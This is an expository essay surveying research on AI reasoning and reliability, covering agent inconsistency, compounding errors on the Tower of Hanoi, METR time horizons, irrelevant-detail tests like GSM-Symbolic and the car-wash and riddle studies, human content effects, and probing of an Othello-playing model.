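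### Failures caused by unclear tasks

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) investigates why agents that operate a computer through its screen perform inconsistently. An agent running GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. It succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about 42% of the tasks.

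Randomness in sampling caused only part of the unreliability. Setting the temperature to zero and removing variation in the models' arithmetic made two small models more reliable and a third less reliable. The share of tasks that the third, a version of Qwen, completed in all three attempts fell from 22% to 17%.

Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote each task to spell out what would count as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 61% to 67%. An agent that interprets an ambiguous request differently on different attempts may be interpreting it reasonably each time, even though the benchmark accepts only one interpretation. However, the researchers wrote the clearer instructions using the benchmark's grading scripts, which ordinary users don't have.

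Even with the clearer instructions, the GPT-5 agent succeeded on 68% of individual attempts, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of its failures on repeated runs. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to the screen reduced how often Claude succeeded on all three attempts from 61% to 56%.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. In talks from 2023 onwards, Yann LeCun argued that this is a basic flaw in producing text one token at a time. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any error is fatal, then the chance of getting through *n* steps is

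*P*(all correct) = *p*ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer.

In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one. Moving *n* discs means moving the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then the largest, then the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten discs take 1,023 moves. A player who gets 99.9% of moves right will complete all of them about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³). At 99% per move, the figure is about 0.003%.

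The arithmetic is correct, but it can support either side. LeCun used it to argue that long answers are bound to go wrong. It also shows that a player who knows exactly how to solve the puzzle, but slips on average once in a thousand moves, will still fail almost two times out of three.

The formula assumes that a language model never corrects an error. In reasoning mode, a model can detect a mistake in its working and go back to correct it. If it catches nine errors out of ten in time, the chance of a fatal error per move falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the chance of completing the ten-disc puzzle rises from 36% to 90%. If one token in a thousand irreversibly ruined the answer, a working of 50,000 tokens would succeed about twice in 10²² attempts. Models do reach correct answers through very long workings, so their fatal errors must be much rarer than that, or they must recover from many of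 their mistakes.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without reasoning mode, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, became popular with sceptics. The researchers used puzzles because they could make them harder without changing the rules. Reasoning mode brought little benefit on easy puzzles but helped on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy collapsed to zero.

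Two findings suggested that the collapse was more than an accumulation of small errors. Each model wrote out less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which it failed, although it had plenty of tokens left. Models also collapsed at about the same point on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt gave them the solution method and they only had to follow it.

Critics soon found problems with the tests. Alex Lawsen pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some versions of the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of characters cross in a small boat, had no solution. Under the puzzle's rules, six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat with three seats, yet the researchers counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen wrote the paper partly as a joke, and it lists Claude Opus as an author.

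Lawsen also argued that the largest towers needed more output than the models' limit of about 64,000 tokens. At roughly ten tokens a move, that limit is enough for twelve discs (4,095 moves) but not for thirteen (8,191), so a failure with fifteen discs is not evidence about the models' ability to reason. Models could write a short program to print the moves for fifteen discs when Lawsen asked for that instead.

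The output limit can't explain failures at eight or ten discs, though. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated some of the tests and found that models still had trouble at around eight discs. But when they tested only solvable versions of River Crossing, the models solved puzzles with more than a hundred pairs.

One of Apple's comparisons is harder to dismiss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time, but failed a solvable River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. If errors were equally likely on every move, the model should have done better on the shorter puzzle. The researchers suggested that River Crossing puzzles of that size are rare on the web, while the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise. This explanation would support the sceptics, because a general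 method shouldn't depend so heavily on how familiar the puzzle is.

Later work avoided the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports completing a twenty-disc tower, which took 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and had each call to the model produce a single move. Software discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to contain errors. For each move, it kept sampling replies until one candidate was several votes ahead of any other.

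Suppose the required lead is three votes, each vote is right with probability *p*, and, as the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same move. The right move then wins with probability

*p*³ / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³)

At 99% accuracy per vote, the wrong move wins about once in 970,000 steps.

| Accuracy per vote | 1,023 moves, no voting | 1,023 moves, with voting | 1,048,575 moves, with voting |
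|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.003% | 99.9% | 34% |
| 99.9% | 36% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

Voting corrects errors only if they are scattered. If a model favours the wrong move in some position, more votes will make the mistake more certain. The researchers also supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the model didn't have to plan anything. Their result refutes the idea that small errors must ruin any long task, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 mini could have worked out the solution alone.

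### How long a task agents can complete

METR studies the same problem with realistic work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the task lengths mentioned earlier time horizons. To estimate them, METR gives an agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

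METR's 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model succeeds at nearly everything in the test set. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

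A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length. Extending that curve from those two figures would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

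Figures from real work are lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own research. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. The extrapolation is based on a general index of model ability, not on METR tests of the same models, so the gap of more than a hundredfold isn't a measured difference between benchmark tasks and real work. Still, METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

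Agents also seem to do worse when the work depends on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

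The level of these estimates is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that allowing for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

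Compounding errors explain only part of why agents fail more often at longer tasks. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. The length of task an agent completes 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) would then be about 32% of the length it completes 50% of the time. For GPT-5, this gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, whereas METR estimated 25 minutes.

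An agent isn't equally likely to fail at all tasks of the same length, though the simple model also suggests it should be. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails certain tasks on every run is unreliable in the sense that its average success rate is low, but anyone who has seen it attempt those tasks can predict how it will do on them.

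### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the speaker's use of it, is useful for understanding failures like these. People lose track of long sentences, get distracted and misspeak. Linguists don't conclude that these speakers don't know the grammar of their language, because performance depends on memory, attention and the situation as well as on competence.

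A failure may therefore have a cause other than a missing ability. A model that runs out of tokens at the thirteenth disc has reached its output limit. The agents that did better with clearer instructions could already do some of the tasks they had been failing. If a model makes one wrong move in a thousand and the vote corrects that move, the model could already make the right one.

Good performance can also be misleading. The program that solves the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, so a model that writes it may have remembered it. The network that used rulers to recognise malignant skin lesions also had an excellent score. Even the million correct moves by GPT-4.1 mini show only that it can choose the next move when given a strategy, not that it can find the strategy itself.

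Anyone defending a model can abuse this distinction by calling every failure a slip. To support that claim, they need to show that the model can do the task under other conditions, for example with a clearer instruction or more room to write. Repeating the task also helps, because slips vary from run to run and so are usually not the most common answer. If the most common answer is wrong, that is better evidence of a missing or faulty method, as with the models in the car wash test that strongly preferred walking. Even then, a different prompt may bring out the right answer.

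The sceptical argument's weakest premise is that a system that understood a task would not fail at it unpredictably. This confuses competence with performance. People have lapses on tasks they understand, and a player who understood the method for the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi perfectly but slipped on a very small fraction of moves would usually fail. The premise that models fail unpredictably at tasks they can do is better supported, although ambiguous instructions and faulty answer keys account for some of the failures.

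Sceptics could replace the weak premise with the narrower claim that a system that understood a task would not keep failing when only irrelevant details changed. This claim allows for occasional mistakes, and some evidence fits it. Many agents in the Princeton study did worse when the instructions were reworded, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed an 11-move puzzle after it had mastered a more familiar one of 31 moves. Such failures suggest that an answer depends on how a question looks, which is a much better reason than unreliability to suspect pattern matching.

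## Pattern matching and the tests meant to detect it

People mean different things when they say that a language model only matches patterns. Some mean that it repeats text from its training data. Others mean that it recognises a familiar kind of problem, as a mathematician might recognise a familiar kind of equation. A GSM8K problem used as an example in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) helps to separate these meanings. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? The answer is $18, and a model could reach it in at least five ways.

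### Five ways to get $18

In verbatim recall, the model has stored the question and its answer, and it outputs 18 because 18 followed this text in training. If the question were changed to say the ducks laid 20 eggs, the model would still output 18, although the right answer would be $26.

A model that fits a remembered template keeps the outline of a solution and puts in new numbers. The template here might be "subtract the small numbers from the big one and multiply by the price". This gives the right answer for 20 eggs, but it also subtracts any other small number in the question. If the problem mentioned that three of the eggs were brown, a model using this template would answer $12.

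Interpolating between examples means estimating an answer from the answers to similar questions. Suppose a farmer keeps seven eggs and sells the rest, and a model has learned only that 16 eggs at $2 each bring in $18 and that 20 eggs at $4 each bring in $52. For 18 eggs at $3 each, halfway between the two examples, the model would answer $35, halfway between $18 and $52. The right answer is $33. More examples would bring the estimate closer, but it could still be far off for numbers outside the range they cover.

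A model can also apply an abstract pattern to new content. In the egg problem, the pattern is to start with a stock, subtract what gets used, and convert the remainder at a fixed rate. A model that recognises this pattern could also solve a problem about a 16-litre tank that loses three litres to a leak and four to watering roses, where each remaining litre runs a fountain for two minutes.

Finally, the model might run a learned procedure that goes through the problem sentence by sentence and works out how each one changes the number of eggs. It would subtract 3 and then 4 from 16 to get 9, then multiply 9 by $2 to get $18. The same procedure would work for any number of eggs and any number of breakfasts. Adding that the shells are brown wouldn't change the answer, because shell color doesn't affect the number of eggs.

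Whether these processes exclude reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. By that definition, a model that recalls the answer verbatim isn't reasoning about this problem, since the goal isn't new and there are no steps. A model that interpolates isn't reasoning either, because averaging known answers isn't a logical step. Template fitting is a borderline case, because the model does subtract, but it does so because of how the problem looks, not because of what happens to the eggs.

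Applying an abstract pattern can still be reasoning, and people call it analogy when a person does it. Most people would also call applying a learned procedure reasoning in arithmetic, but a pocket calculator runs procedures too, so the model must also work out which procedure the problem needs. "It only matches patterns" is therefore an objection to the claim that a model reasons if "patterns" means recall, interpolation or crude templates, but not if it means abstract patterns or procedures.

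One answer can involve several of these processes. A child who works through the egg problem properly still recalls that twice nine is eighteen. Varoquaux, who writes about AI for the French newspaper Les Echos, points out that someone who has memorised every sum of two numbers below ten can go further only by learning how addition works or by memorising more. But he also mentions Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's 1987 conjecture that accumulated knowledge lets a system solve new tasks with less learning. If they are right, a large memory may be part of intelligence rather than a substitute for it.

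### What changing the question can reveal

All five processes give $18, so researchers alter the problem and see what happens to the answer. Varoquaux describes an example from Thomas McCoy and colleagues where a model calculates (9/5)*x* + 32 very well but has trouble with (7/5)*x* + 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the internet, while the second has no particular use. Someone who knows how to multiply and add should do about equally well on both.

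An altered problem is useful only if different processes would lead to different answers, so that wrong answers are informative too. If a familiar problem has 16 eggs, of which seven are used and the rest sold at $2 each, the answer is $18. When the number of eggs is changed to 20, an answer of $18 suggests recall. When the problem instead adds that three of the eggs are brown, an answer of $12 suggests that the model followed a template and subtracted those three as well. An answer of $17 in either case would look more like a slip. The altered version should also be no harder for someone who knows the method, because otherwise a lower score may only mean that the problem became more difficult. Giving people the same questions helps to check this.

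### Oliver's kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, created the best-known altered problems. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, filled each template in 50 ways, and tested 25 models on the results. They also made versions with added conditions that complicated the calculation, and versions with an added clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers for some of the models.

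| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to the best models' scores. Some weaker models lost several points, which Mirzadeh and colleagues thought might be due to contamination. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that this analysis treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact. There is no significant drop in a test that allows for chance in both scores, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions. Adding conditions to the problems greatly lowered the small models' scores, but extra conditions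 make a problem harder for anyone.

Adding an irrelevant clause to the problems is more revealing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and a small Llama 3 model subtracted the five small ones and got 185. In another problem, Liam's school supplies cost $291, and prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, subtracted the 10% and answered $261.90. Models generally did no better when shown eight worked solutions to the same problem with different numbers and no irrelevant clause.

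These errors look like template fitting. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained similar problems in which such a remark did require subtraction, and conclude that the models' reasoning may be closer to "sophisticated pattern matching" than to logic. Another possible explanation is that schoolbooks rarely give a number for no reason, so a reader may assume that the small kiwis are meant to be left out of the count. Mirzadeh and colleagues expected a schoolchild with a real grasp of maths to do better, but they compared the models only with each other.

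### Irrelevant details and newer models

The Apple team never released its problems with irrelevant clauses, according to Qu and Gomes, so later results come from re-creations. In Qu and Gomes's re-creation, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed distracting clauses for each template and a person chose among them. They also wrote a control version of each problem that mentioned the same number more neutrally, to separate the effect of a misleading clause from the effect of a longer question.

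Llama 3.3 70B still used the irrelevant number in some wrong answers, which came from 37 of the 100 templates. Qu and Gomes traced the failure to the part of the model's computation that determines which operations to perform. They think the model has an orderly procedure for word problems and that the irrelevant clause corrupts one stage of it. If they are right, the kiwi error doesn't show that a model lacks such a procedure.

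An example in *DIMSUM* (2025) fits this account. When the researchers added an outline of the kiwi problem that marked the five small kiwis as background, even Llama 2 13B, a weak model from 2023, answered correctly. With the outline, the model didn't have to decide whether that detail was background, which the stronger models had got wrong.

The weakness also appears in newer models and on harder problems than school maths. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage reduced accuracy from about 59% to 46%. Accuracy fell for 37 of the models, by as much as 27 points, and was essentially unchanged for the other one. Models that use a reasoning mode by default lost about as much accuracy as models without one. However, they changed their answers between repeats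 more often, while the models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't reduce the loss caused by the irrelevant passage. Models also rated the problems that included the passage as easier, although they got them wrong more often. Akimitsu didn't add neutral text of the same length to the other versions, so some of the loss could come from length alone. The comparison also doesn't show how much the same passage would distract an economics student.

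### The car wash, and why tests need pairs

A model that ignored every aside would get the kiwi problem right. But it would fail if the problem said the five kiwis were rotten and Oliver threw them away, which would make the answer 185. A test with only irrelevant asides can't distinguish ignoring asides from understanding the problem. The car-wash problem has the same weakness.

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the car wash problem to a Mastodon post by a user called Kévin, who asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking. When the company Opper AI put the question to 53 models in February 2026, only five answered correctly every time. *BrainBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 40% on questions of this type. It argues that models fail because walking is usually the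 sensible way to cover a short distance, and this common pattern overrides their knowledge that a car wash needs a car.

The models can often apply that knowledge under other conditions. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in 100 out of 100 attempts when given short instructions for structuring its reasoning. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts, it recommended driving in six of 20 attempts with one and in none with the other. The model therefore had the competence to answer correctly, but its performance depended on the prompt.

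But a model that recommends driving may simply favour driving, without taking into account that the car is needed. *The Model Says Walk* tested this by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The car is needed at every distance, so a model that understood this should always strongly prefer driving. Instead, all seven models became less inclined to walk as the distance grew, just as they did when the trip was for coffee. The need for the car only made them more inclined to drive at every distance. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that got the original question right, had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

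The researchers then wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small change reverses the sensible choice. In one, changing a couch to a lamp is enough, because a person can carry a lamp. Each scenario offers an easy option, such as walking, and a more demanding one, such as driving. If a model picks the demanding option with probability *p*ₐ when the situation requires it and *p*ᵣ when it doesn't, its selectivity is

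*S* = *p*ₐ − *p*ᵣ

A model that always drives gets every car-wash question right but has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0. These are the results for six of the ten models, which the researchers tested in July 2026:

| | Demanding option when needed | Demanding option when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
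| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

The best models score close to the human raters, though the human score is inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed. Every model chose the demanding option unnecessarily more often than it missed a case that required it. The missed cases were concentrated in scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of these scenarios, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did.

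The models ran with their default reasoning settings. DeepSeek R1, which uses a reasoning mode by default, came close to the human raters, so using such a mode doesn't rule out good selectivity. The researchers didn't compare long and short reasoning in the same model. They asked four models to think step by step, which changed selectivity by little more than 0.01 in either direction.

### "The Riddle Riddle"

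Fascendini and colleagues also used pairs. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. In another riddle, the solver must name something that has keys but can't open locks, and the answer is a piano. In the altered version, it must have keys and be able to open locks, so a locksmith is an acceptable answer.

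Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. They got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The researchers also recruited 100 people through Princeton University, who each wrote answers to three real riddles and three altered ones. The people got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. The overall scores, 68% for the models and 66% for the people, don't show this difference.

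When models got altered riddles wrong, 90.8% of their errors came from answering as if there were a trick. People's errors on the unaltered riddles were more mixed, with 57.6% coming from taking the question too literally.

The test in which models had to continue each real riddle from its first 40% suggests that their mistakes on the altered versions came from remembering the original answers. Models that could reproduce more of the riddles tended to solve more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. When a model's continuation was one standard deviation closer to the original, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of answering the altered version correctly were 24% lower. Difficulty alone would not produce this pattern, but a remembered answer would, because it is right for the original riddle and wrong for the altered one.

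| Model | Riddles continued almost word for word | Real riddles right | Altered riddles right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
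| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

(These are raw percentages. Adjusting for differences between the riddles puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 99% and 30%.)

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception, because it had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got most of the altered ones right. Memorising a riddle therefore doesn't force a model to use it. The selectivity measure from the car-wash research compares how often models look for a trick in real riddles and in altered ones. On average, models did so in 83% of answers to real riddles and 50% of answers to altered ones, a difference of 33 percentage points. The difference was 52 points for people (63% and 12%) and about 94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the average model was therefore responding to more than the form of a riddle.

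Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for a trick is a reasonable bet, since nearly every text that sounds like a riddle has one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the particular question needs a trick. That reply is fair, but the models and the people answered under different conditions. Each model saw one question at a time, whereas each person saw six and could notice that some had no trick. The researchers also excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but the models had memorized many of them.

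The main limit of the study is that no model used a reasoning mode. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, so models had little room to work anything out before answering. People had no time limit, and a session with six questions lasted about half an hour. The results are good evidence of how models answer immediately, but they don't show how the same models would do with time to check whether the cowboy's departure needs explaining. A reasoning mode might not fix every error, since it didn't protect models from Akimitsu's irrelevant passages.

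### How people reason

Arguments based on altered problems usually assume that irrelevant details don't affect a person who understands the problem. Psychologists have had reasons to doubt this since the 1960s, when Peter Wason devised his selection task. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they would need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side.

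The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, and typically only about one in ten gets it right. But in the early 1980s Richard Griggs and James Cox tested people on a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. Each of the four cards showed a person's drink or age. Most participants correctly checked the beer drinker and the underage person, although the logic is the same.

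*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites this and other research on content effects, which are changes in people's reasoning that depend on a problem's subject and not on its logical form. These effects occur even with simple rules. Lupyan found in 2013 that people who can explain what makes a number even often mistake 798 for an odd number. Many who get it right still consider it "less even" than 400.

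Studdiford and Lupyan tested whether people and models have trouble with the same everyday situations. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with a blank and two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. Other questions were about knocking things over or about directions. For example, if Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali.

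People got 71% right, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-5.2 got 87% and DeepSeek-R1 got 90%. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers most resembled people's, got only 61%. The researchers divided the questions into 22 groups by topic and format, and the groups that were hard for people were mostly hard for Gemma too, with a correlation of 0.89. People and Gemma both did better with distant landmarks than with nearby objects. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still to the north, but people got questions like this about nearby objects right only 58% of the time, compared with 64% for cities and other distant places.

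Some differences were much larger. 79% of people answered that coffee on the table would get colder after Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% gave that answer when the story had stew instead of coffee. Readers may assume that the stove wouldn't be in the story if it had nothing to do with the stew, much as a model might assume that Oliver's small kiwis matter. But these people presumably know that a stove heats only what is on it.

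Carelessness doesn't explain the errors well either. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of people and, later in the session, repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People who made a mistake the first time had nearly four times the odds of making one the second time, and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers. By the standard sceptics apply to models, a consistent error over an irrelevant detail would show that these people weren't really reasoning.

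### Switching off parts of the models

Similar errors can have different causes, so Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models they could inspect. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. For each head, they compared the effects of two changes to a question. Changing "the painting is north of Ali" to "the mountain is north of Ali" doesn't affect the correct answer, but changing "north" to "south" does. They classified a head as content-sensitive if the irrelevant change had more effect on the model's answer through that head, and as abstraction-sensitive if the relevant change did.

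The models had both kinds of head. Switching off the content-sensitive heads in Gemma 4 12B quickly made its answers less like people's. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive ones had less effect than switching off heads at random. This difference also held on average over 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models give human-like answers because they match patterns, and that people's everyday reasoning probably relies heavily on pattern matching too.

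The experiment supports the conclusion about the models better than the one about people. Nobody switched off any part of a human brain, and a model trained on human writing could reproduce human mistakes through a different mechanism. The measure also partly guarantees the result. In a follow-up, many questions differed only in an irrelevant object, such as coffee or stew, so a head that ignored the object couldn't help a model match people's different answers to them.

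The intervention also left out the most accurate models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, because the researchers couldn't examine their attention heads. These models resembled people less because they avoided many human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that they have learned abstractions better suited to each task, without being more abstract in general. They offer this as the simplest explanation but haven't tested it.

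### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Fascendini and colleagues found that people and models fail in opposite directions, while Studdiford and Lupyan found that they make similar mistakes. The results are compatible, because a system that relies on familiar patterns should make the mistakes its experience encourages, and the questions draw on different experience. Models have read famous riddles many times and can often recite them, whereas most people in the Princeton study didn't know the ones they saw, so it isn't surprising that the models were quicker to look for a trick. Stoves, tables and spilled drinks are familiar to everyone, and models have learned about them from what people write, so people and models should make similar mistakes about them.

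The studies also measured different things. Fascendini and colleagues compared average accuracy on two kinds of question. Studdiford and Lupyan mainly looked at which questions were harder, and two groups can find the same questions hard even if one does much better overall. The model that matched people most closely was fairly small, while most models in the riddle study were among the strongest available.

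"The Riddle Riddle" gives good evidence that memorised riddles influence the quick answers of most of the models tested. It can't show that people avoid pattern matching, because looking for a literal answer could also be a habit, one that helps with altered riddles and hurts with real ones. Studdiford and Lupyan's behavioural results show that people are also sensitive to irrelevant details, so this sensitivity alone can't disqualify a system as a reasoner unless it disqualifies people too. The results don't show that a person and a model reach the same answer in the same way.

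This is a problem for the claim that a system that understood a task would not keep failing when only irrelevant details changed, because people who understand stoves keep failing at the stew question. Sceptics could instead ask whether a system can recognise its mistake when it has time to think or a reason to check. Studdiford and Lupyan believe people can, even though some of their participants defended their errors. The evidence for models is mixed. The right instructions fixed the car-wash answer, but asking for explanations didn't make Akimitsu's models any less vulnerable to irrelevant passages.

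A model may pass such a test without working out the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro would give the same answers whether it checked each riddle for a trick or had learned from training examples that some riddles have been altered.

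## What has been found inside the models

Testing Gemini 3.1 Pro on more altered riddles wouldn't show how it solves them, because a model with enough stored answers can pass any fixed test. Even when there are too many possible questions to store, a model could score very well by combining templates, partial methods and some recall. Researchers have to study the model's internal computation to find out how it reaches its answers.

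Anyone who has a model's weights can record every intermediate number the model calculates. Researchers call these numbers activations. Many come from neurons, small units that each combine numbers from earlier in the calculation. It is hard to find out what, if anything, activations stand for.

### Finding a game board in the activations

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the moves of 20 million random but legal games. Its only tokens were the names of the 60 squares where players can put a disc. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, the move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Remembering whole games can't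 explain this, because a version trained without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The researchers looked for a board inside the model by training probes, which are small programs that learn to predict some fact from a model's activations. Here the fact was whether a square is empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least a fifth of the squares. Slightly more complex probes were wrong about as few as 1.7%.

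A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Li and colleagues also probed a network with random weights, which couldn't play at all. The more complex probes got about 26% of the squares wrong, compared with about 47% for always guessing "empty". Such a network still preserves some information about the moves, and a capable probe can work out part of the board from that itself. Information can also be present in a model without affecting its answer, just as a car's odometer records distance without affecting the steering.

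The researchers therefore adjusted the activations partway through a calculation until the probe read a slightly different board, for example with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one, and then let the model finish. If the model uses this representation of the board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Measured against those moves, its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, over 1,000 cases. In another 1,000 cases, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06 even though no legal game can reach the edited boards, so the model couldn't have taken the right moves from remembered games. If a world model is an internal representation that mirrors something and helps to predict it, this network has a world model of an Othello board.

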